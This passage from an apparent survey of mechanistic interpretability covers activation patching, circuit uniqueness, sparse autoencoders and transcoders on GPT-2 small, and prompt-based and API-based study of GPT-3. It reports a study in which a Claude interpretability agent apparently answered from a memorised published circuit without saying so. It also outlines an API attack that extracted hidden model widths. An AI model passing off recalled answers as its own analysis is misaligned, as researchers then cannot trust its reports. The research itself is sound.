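The output weights discard $v_1$, but the patch has also moved the activation by $\delta/2$ along $v_2$. The model's answer may change as if the patch had swapped the information the model uses, although neither direction carries that information to the output in normal runs. GPT-2 small has many directions like $v_1$, because each feed-forward block converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the block's output.

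A search for any direction whose patch changes the answer can easily find such a mixture. In the names task, one search found a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to encode a name's position, although that block contributes almost nothing to the task. The study also connects this to fact editing. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights, so ROME could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them.

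The researchers consider it implausible that the block really carries the information along two directions whose effects normally cancel. The mathematics allows this, but almost every feed-forward block between two communicating heads would then need such a pair. They don't reject patching single directions in general. They found one direction that does encode the position signal, and confirmed its role with further experiments that drew on what Wang and colleagues already knew about the circuit. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem than directions among a block's neurons.

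### Does a task have only one circuit?

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 that perform the names task when all other edges carry zeros. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name first in every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit.

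They describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. They see a circuit as one of many valid ways to produce a behaviour. Their mathematical argument is that a model has so many possible sets of edges that very different sets can add up to nearly the same output, and small differences in output don't matter if the right answer leads by a clear margin.

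The conclusion depends on what counts as performing the task. Some of the variety among the circuits comes from an easy test, in which a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used another search method, edge pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% if the circuits had to produce the right answer, but by 34% if they had to reproduce all of GPT-2's next-token probabilities.

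The smallest circuit found shows how easy the test is. It has three edges, which connect the input to the first feed-forward block, that block to the values of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. This circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, normally makes the right name less likely. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head probably attends to all positions equally, so it suppresses the repeated name twice and the other name once, and the right name comes out ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting, which GPT-2 doesn't do.

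Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. These results are hard to interpret because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it. When the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately.

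These results are also a problem for benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) rewards circuits that perform well with as few components as possible. A small circuit like the one through head 10.7 could score well and still explain little about the model's normal computation.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports similar ambiguity for small groups of neurons in three families of language models. It tested every subset of each group and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

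### Circuits that a model already knows

After a search finds a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each part does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for this. The agent received the components of a known circuit and could run the logit lens, inspect attention and patch activations on prompts it wrote. Another model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones on six tasks, including the names, greater-than and coloured-objects tasks.

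The agent did fairly well, but no better than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. The researchers also asked Claude what it knew about the names circuit without giving it any data. It named all 16 heads that Wang and colleagues classify as previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition or name mover heads, and its only mistake was to include heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. A correct explanation of this circuit could therefore come from memory.

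That was easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations also didn't use the published terms, and they contained mistakes even though the model had learned the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude used the experimental results at all by mixing them with scrambled versions. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the performance. The good results at moderate noise are ambiguous, because Claude may have remembered the answer or may still have been able to see the pattern. A related problem is that Claude could often guess plausible roles from the task alone, even for circuits it couldn't recall.

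Published explanations aren't always right. Earlier work labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 varied texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK matrices and the OV matrices separately, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads. They then scored how well a grouping keeps similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. Merullo and colleagues' classes for the coloured-objects task scored only 0.02, so by this measure, the heads in them are about as close to another class as to their own.

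## Splitting GPT-2's activations into sparse features

The circuits described so far consist of heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them. If a head or block does several unrelated jobs, researchers who study it in a single task learn little about what it does elsewhere. Many researchers have therefore turned to features, which are single directions in the activations that may represent, for example, text about astronomy or a name that has occurred before.

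### More features than dimensions

A model can store more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\;0),\qquad v_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\;\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad v_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\;-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It finds the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel and the procedure finds none of them.

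This is superposition, the common explanation for polysemantic neurons. The first coordinate in the example behaves like such a neuron because it changes with all three features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks learn similar arrangements when they have to compress inputs that are mostly zero. In 768 dimensions, many thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in the example.

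### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It is a separate network with an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((x-b)W_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=fW_{\mathrm{dec}}+b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

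$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so people or language models have to label them afterwards.

The second term also makes active features too weak. If one feature with a true strength of 3 makes up the whole activation, the loss is lowest when its estimated strength is $3-\lambda/2$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest values of $f$. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features stopped activating during training, but in their largest autoencoder only 7% did.

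GPT-2 small became a common testbed because this research took little compute on a model its size. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published an autoencoder for the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. His model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists about 25,000 features per autoencoder (32 times the width of the stream) and reports training on 300 million tokens of web text. Neuronpedia put the features online, so researchers could study them without training their own autoencoders.

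Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested their method on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on GPT-4. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced the release of the GPT-2 small autoencoders, along with a viewer for features from both models. One GPT-4 feature responds to phrases about people or things being flawed, but OpenAI said many others had no clear pattern.

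### What each head appears to do

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the researchers used autoencoders to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, before the output matrix mixes them. Each head contributes 64 numbers, so every feature direction $d_i$ divides into 12 slices, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from head $k$:

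$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

One member of the team then read the ten features that each head contributed to most. In the early layers, the features were mostly about individual words and word pairs. They became more abstract in the middle layers and returned to grammar in the final layers.

| Layers | Typical features | Examples of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single words, word pairs, short phrases | 0.1 ("of"), 3.0 (repeated tokens) |
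| 4–6 | Verbs, repeated sequences | 4.11 (previous token), 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 (induction) |
| 7–9 | Reasons, comparisons, specific concepts | 7.9 (justifications), 8.5 ("either A or B"), 9.9 (copying names) |
| 10–11 | Tense, hypothetical statements, grammar | 10.5 ("if", "would"), 10.6 (official titles) |

All ten features were related for only 14 heads. Another eight had one or two exceptions, four had two clear groups, and the remaining 118 had no such pattern. Kissane and colleagues estimate from this that at least 90% of the heads do more than one job.

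That figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text, but the annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. Ten features are also too few to show that a head has only one job, so the true share could be lower or higher.

The team did confirm one case without using the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seems to copy digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and complete the random-looking ends of web addresses, among other tasks. On test sets for both of these tasks, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had classed the same head as a backup name mover.

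The survey also showed a difference between two induction heads that had seemed redundant. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 70% of its attention to the expected token even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave less than 30% in that case, but over 70% when two or more matched. Kissane and colleagues then edited natural examples with longer matches so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. This fits Vig and Belinkov's 2019 observation that head 5.1 attends to words in repeated phrases.

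### The position signal and the word "and"

Wang and colleagues had expected the position signal in the names task to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time and found three that mattered most. All three respond to a repeated word, depending on whether the word first appeared before or after "and".

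To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". On a scale where 0% is performance with these outputs set to zero and 100% is normal performance, GPT-2 still reached 93%, so distance can't be what matters. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the figure fell to 43%.

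Kissane and colleagues conclude that position relative to "and" is the only signal. Other replacements suggest that this is too strong, since "plus" left 68% and a comma left 35%. GPT-2 may treat "plus" partly like "and", or it may also use the order of the names.

The features also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads, which were thought to turn attention away from the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that in sentences that begin "When Mary and John", head 8.6 reduces a name mover's attention to "John". But in sentences that begin "When John and Mary", the same head increases attention to the name after "and", which is now the right answer, "Mary". Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the part of the attention score the team examined. They couldn't trace the whole circuit in features, because their autoencoders reconstructed layer 0 and the layers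 from 7 onwards too poorly for this task.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced one sentence for each order from the input to the answer. Both circuits use the same heads, and these largely match the ones Wang and colleagues found. The features differ:

- In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a feature marks "Mary" as the name after "and". At the second "John", another feature records that "and" followed the first "John". The final " to" receives this information, and the name movers look for the name after "and".
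- In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", a feature marks "Mary" as a person the text is likely to be about. The name movers look for such a person instead.

A head-level circuit would not show this difference. Ge and colleagues call the two sets of features completely different, but their lists share several features, including those for the names. They acknowledge that circuits traced on particular inputs may not generalise.

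### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Feed-forward blocks are an obstacle to tracing features through a model. How much an earlier feature changes a block's output depends on everything else in the block's input, because the input passes through 3,072 curved activation functions. A transcoder replaces the block with a sparse approximation. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its input is the block's input $x$ and its target is the block's output $y$:

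$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=fW_{\mathrm{dec}}+b,\qquad \mathrm{loss}=\|y-\hat y\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Suppose an earlier feature with strength $f_i$ writes the direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and $e_j$ is the column of encoder weights for transcoder feature $j$. If one treats the scaling in layer norm as fixed, the earlier feature contributes

$$f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

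to feature $j$. The product in brackets is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and $f_i$ is 4, the contribution is always 2, although other features may still cancel it. Attention is also linear once the attention weights are fixed, so every active feature becomes a weighted sum of earlier ones.

Ge and colleagues used this to trace how GPT-2 small completes the second "WebM" in a sentence about video formats. One feature for "M", from the first feed-forward block, supplied 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", and seven others supplied another 33%. Most of this passed through head 5.1. The two tokens before "M" (" in Web") also repeat, as one would expect if this head specialises in longer matches.

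Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders in parallel, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders, and used them to re-examine the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small.

In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* extended the idea to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its transcoders work across layers, so a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward blocks. For a single prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights, add back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct, and draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features affect each other and the output. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas,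 the graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because a transcoder can match a block's output without computing it the same way. The California experiment is more convincing because it changed the model itself. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, since the method fixes the attention weights.

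### Days of the week in a circle

All these methods assume that each feature has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a counterexample in GPT-2 small. They grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructs. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. An ideal version places day $k$, counting from Monday as 0, at

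$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\Big)$$

No single direction can represent this well. Along the first coordinate, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. An autoencoder can learn a separate feature for each day, but a list of seven features doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. In two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on the circle changed the answer as expected. GPT-2 gets most of these questions wrong, so its circle could not be tested in this way. GPT-2 may not use the circle, since Hanna and colleagues had found a similar curve of years in GPT-2 small, and removing it hardly affected performance.

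### How much do the features leave out?

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does. Setting them to zero worsens predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

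Bloom's autoencoders could reconstruct activations poorly on texts longer than the 128 tokens he had trained them on. On texts up to that length, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions raised GPT-2 small's loss from about 3.3 to less than 3.6. On longer texts, the loss with the layer 1 reconstructions was around 6.

Defenders reply that an autoencoder can be useful for studying one behaviour even if it doesn't preserve everything the model does. This is reasonable if someone then tests the features by intervening on them. Without such a test, a good reconstruction on a narrow set of prompts is weak evidence for the features, because many different sets of directions could produce it.

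The features can also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Some findings do hold across different autoencoders. Kissane et al. and Ge et al. trained theirs separately, and both found features that depend on "and".

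### When GPT-2 fails on "the keys"

A third criticism is that simpler methods often work as well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested this while looking for features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures on the names task from its successes. They used 300 prompts and Bloom's autoencoder for layer 8. GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly, which seems far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported.

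The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name had a higher score than the repeated one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let GPT-2 write its most likely continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the right name, so the name had to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49% in the original study, so one would expect some other word to score higher fairly often. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range of the original study, but Wang and colleagues didn't report this kind of accuracy.

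The feature most strongly associated with failure had a label about encryption keys. It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" to someone. GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the rest. The feature alone doesn't cause the failures, since accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4% when the researchers removed it. The association therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 confuses house keys with cryptographic ones and that this disrupts the names circuit.

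A simpler explanation is that "gave the keys to" has other natural continuations, such as "the car". GPT-2 may often write "the" while giving the right name a higher score than the wrong one. The study doesn't report what GPT-2 wrote when it failed, so this is a guess, but comparing the two names' scores on those prompts would test it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also trained classifiers to predict failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the encryption feature alone scored 0.839. Checking whether the prompt contains "keys" would score 0.838, calculated from their counts, so the feature adds almost nothing to that check. The 100 features most associated with failure scored 0.927 together. They were easier to name than the 768 numbers of the residual stream but predicted failure no better, since those numbers scored 0.929 without any autoencoder.

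They repeated the analysis on five sets of prompts. Failures on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but the encryption feature ranked first in only one set. They used the same autoencoder each time, so this instability comes from the choice of prompts. The analysis did not test variation between training runs.

The most reliable results in this area come from using features to form a hypothesis and then testing it with methods that don't use features. Kissane and colleagues did this for heads 5.1 and 10.2 and for the word "and".

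### Tools in 2026

GPT-2 small was still in use as a testbed in 2026. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists Bloom's and OpenAI's autoencoders from 2024, along with a set of directions called ICA Lens and the model's ordinary feed-forward neurons, both added in 2026. The menu on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, which covers Bloom's first autoencoder, also includes the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and a tool for tracing circuits. The first two don't split activations into a fixed dictionary of sparse features.

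## Studying GPT-3 without its weights

Patching, lenses and sparse autoencoders all need a model's activations, but outsiders could see only the text GPT-3 produced and, for a time, some token probabilities. This access to the original models didn't last. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, an index of blog posts, lists one from January 2024 whose title includes the phrase "the final days of open GPT-3 research".

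Nobody appears to have published a study of GPT-3's individual heads, neurons or circuits. The closest is an analysis in *LoRA* (2021), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) by a team that had the weights. LoRA freezes a model's matrices and learns updates to some of them, each the product of two thin matrices. GPT-3's query matrix in one layer, for all heads together, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one update to it is built from 24,576 numbers. Rank-one updates to the query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, against 73.5% for rank-64 updates.

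The team then compared a rank-four update in layer 48 with the original query matrix. In the directions that the update changed, the original matrix had a strength of 0.32, compared with 0.02 in random directions and 21.67 in its own strongest ones. The update's strength was 6.91, more than 20 times the original matrix's strength in the same directions. The paper suggests that fine-tuning amplifies features that GPT-3 had already learned but made little use of. The ratio depends heavily on the rank, however, and was below 2 with rank-64 updates. The analysis also doesn't show what any of the directions represent.

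*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) came close to probing GPT-3's activations. The researchers used text embeddings that OpenAI sold access to, which came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to compare texts. They trained a linear probe on these embeddings to predict whether GPT-3's answer to an addition or subtraction problem was right. In tests on multiplication and division, the probe's error was 14.0, compared with 17.7 for a predictor that used simple features such as the number of digits. On questions with several right answers, the probe did slightly worse than the simple predictor (31.2 against 29.7). The researchers called their evidence tentative, and the embeddings and the answers came from different versions of GPT-3.

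### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most of what outsiders know about GPT-3 comes from changing its prompts. Brown and colleagues tested eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model no examples of a task (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The weights stayed the same throughout. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size in all three settings, but it rose fastest with many examples. The largest model's accuracy on four of the tasks was:

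| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The examples for WebQuestions don't normally contain the answer to the test question, so GPT-3 must already have had in its weights many of the answers it gave only with examples. On LAMBADA, the examples were fill-in-the-blank sentences, which show that the answer is exactly one word. This format raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

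Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. Accuracy figures can't show which it does, or whether the larger models have better versions of the same mechanism or a different one. Induction heads probably explain only part of the prompt's benefit.

### Frequent, recent and common answers

GPT-3's answers can also depend on irrelevant details of the examples in its prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 XL and three sizes of GPT-3. In one experiment, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had to classify film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled examples. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

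They traced this instability to three biases. First, GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt. On a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, though only 24.7% should have. Second, it favoured answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so recency outweighed frequency. Third, it favoured words that are common in general. When sorting texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

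To correct for all three at once, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with something empty of content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. They then chose the label $y$ that maximises

$$\frac{p(y\mid\text{examples},\,x)}{p(y\mid\text{examples},\,\text{N/A})}$$

where $x$ is the real test input. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". Suppose it gives "Positive" 58% for a real review. The ratios are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is "Negative".

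The correction often helped a great deal. Without any examples, the largest model's accuracy on the 14 topics rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. This gain of 37.7 points is larger than the 30-point maximum given in the abstract. The correction made little difference where GPT-3 was already accurate. With eight film reviews as examples, the largest model scored 95.6% before and 95.3% after.

Dividing the probabilities is equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount from each label's logit. Since this worked so well, much of the bias must act like a constant that GPT-3 adds to the logits regardless of the review. This doesn't show which components produce the bias. Induction heads may well cause the repeated answers, because each example has the same word, such as "Sentiment", just before its label. At the last "Sentiment", these heads would attend to the earlier labels and raise their logits. They would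 explain the recency bias only if they also attended more strongly to later matches. GPT-2 XL showed similar instability and benefited from the same correction, so researchers could test this explanation by removing the heads from that model.

### Do the labels have to be right?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the examples in the prompt with random ones. They used 26 datasets, 16 examples per prompt and six language models, including GPT-2 large, GPT-J and GPT-3. They ran each model in two ways, predicting either the label from the input or the input from the label, and counted these as 12 models. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all 12. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

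Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. For models that predict the label, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels of the right kind. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how the prompt is laid out.

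The evidence for GPT-3 is thinner than for the open models, because the researchers could afford to test it on only six datasets, with three random samples of examples instead of five. They also had to assume that the "davinci" model they paid for was the one with 175 billion parameters. Random labels are a fairly mild test, since with two possible labels about half will be right by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no examples. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalysed such experiments and found that the labels mattered more in some settings than in others.

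*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped the labels on the examples in the prompt, so a model that followed them would give wrong answers. In many model families, this lowered the accuracy of large models but not of small ones. The pattern was clearest in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 mostly didn't show it, probably because its accuracy was often near chance even before the swap. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest original GPT-3 model was at chance, while the largest InstructGPT model scored over 80%.

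RTE is also one of the six datasets on which Min and colleagues tested GPT-3. If GPT-3 was only guessing on RTE, changing the labels could not have lowered its accuracy, which may explain some of its apparent insensitivity to them. This explanation is uncertain because accuracy on RTE depends on the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues measured up to 66.2% with the largest GPT-3.

Results for instruction-trained models may not apply to the original GPT-3 either. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction training weakens a model's ability to follow swapped labels. Further training on arbitrary labels restored much of this ability in three sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, improving results by 26.5 to 34.0 points.

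If randomly changing the labels on the examples in a prompt barely affects GPT-3's performance, the model may be using the examples to recognise a familiar task, which it then does in its usual way. A model that follows swapped labels has to infer the rule from the example pairs. GPT-3 could do both, and examining its internals would help to distinguish the two processes.

### Function vectors

Researchers did look inside GPT-J for a representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used over 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task $t$, they averaged the output of each attention head $h$ at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then ran prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$, and measured how much the probability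 of the right answer rose. The ten heads with the largest effects across tasks, out of 448 in GPT-J, form a set $A$. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector at layer 9 made GPT-J do the task without examples. Across six tasks, its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the same method raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

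Later layers must produce the answer, because the function vector doesn't contain it. A fixed vector that moved "hot" to "cold" would have to point the other way to move "cold" to "hot", so adding the same vector can't do both. The vector also had little effect when the researchers added it near the end of the network. This fits the idea that examples activate an ability the model already has. But when the answers were shuffled, GPT-J's accuracy on these tasks fell to only 39.1%, a much larger drop than Min and colleagues found, though some of it was due to the selection of questions. Correct pairs evidently matter more when the answer can be almost any word than when there are only a few possible labels.

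The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats function-vector heads and induction heads as different mechanisms. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a vector from a single prompt instead of averaging across prompts, and reports using more function-vector heads in models with more heads overall. That doesn't predict how many GPT-3 would have, because researchers choose how many to include. Todd and colleagues scaled the number with the size of the model, from 10 heads in GPT-J to 100 in Llama 2 70B. The brittleness that *Steering off Course* reported is another reason not to assume that function vectors would work in GPT-3.

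### Glitch tokens

Research on open models led directly to one discovery about GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, noticed strange tokens while studying the embeddings of open GPT models. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they put such tokens into prompts for GPT-3 models, the models behaved erratically, sometimes insulting Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's output vary at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and should give the same output each time. Perhaps several tokens were almost tied for most likely, so tiny rounding differences determined which one was picked.

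GPT-3 had the same weakness because it uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Some tokens in that vocabulary may never appear in a model's training text, in which case the model never learns how to respond to them. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, such as GPT-J, the input vector for such a token would stay close to its random starting point, apart from any general shrinking of the weights. It would therefore look unusual to someone inspecting the embeddings.

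Later work supports this account. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) described glitch tokens in various models as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from training. Land and Bartolo developed ways to find them from the tokeniser, the weights and the model's responses to prompts. But the success with GPT-3 depended on a shared vocabulary and similar training text, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 processes these tokens, or any others, with the same heads and neurons as GPT-2 or GPT-J.

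### How outputs reveal a model's width

A model's outputs also carry some information about its architecture. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's API to find that the vectors in two smaller models, ada and babbage, had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. These widths match the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in Brown and colleagues' list, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that ada and babbage are those models.

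The width can be detected from the logits because the unembedding computes them from a much shorter vector. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt, so all possible outputs lie in a plane within the three-dimensional space of logits. In the same way, ada's logits for tens of thousands of tokens can vary in only 1,024 independent directions.

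The method gave 757 dimensions for GPT-2 small instead of 768, because the model's outputs vary in only about 757 directions. The 11 missing dimensions are probably related to the dozen or so directions that entropy neurons write to, which Stolfo and colleagues found the unembedding barely uses. Researchers can't learn what a model computes from its width alone. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method.

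### From GPT-2 and GPT-J to GPT-3

Researchers therefore have to generalise from other models to learn about GPT-3's heads and neurons. There are close similarities, and the smallest model in the GPT-3 series has the same width and number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Several mechanisms also appear in models of very different sizes. Researchers have found induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, and function vectors in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. It would be surprising if GPT-3 had no induction heads.

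Specific circuits are much less likely to carry over to GPT-3. Wang and colleagues already found differences between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on the names task, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as medium. GPT-3 also behaves differently. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples as mostly absent in GPT-2. Llama 2 70B is closer to GPT-3 in size, but it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, so it isn't a close substitute either.

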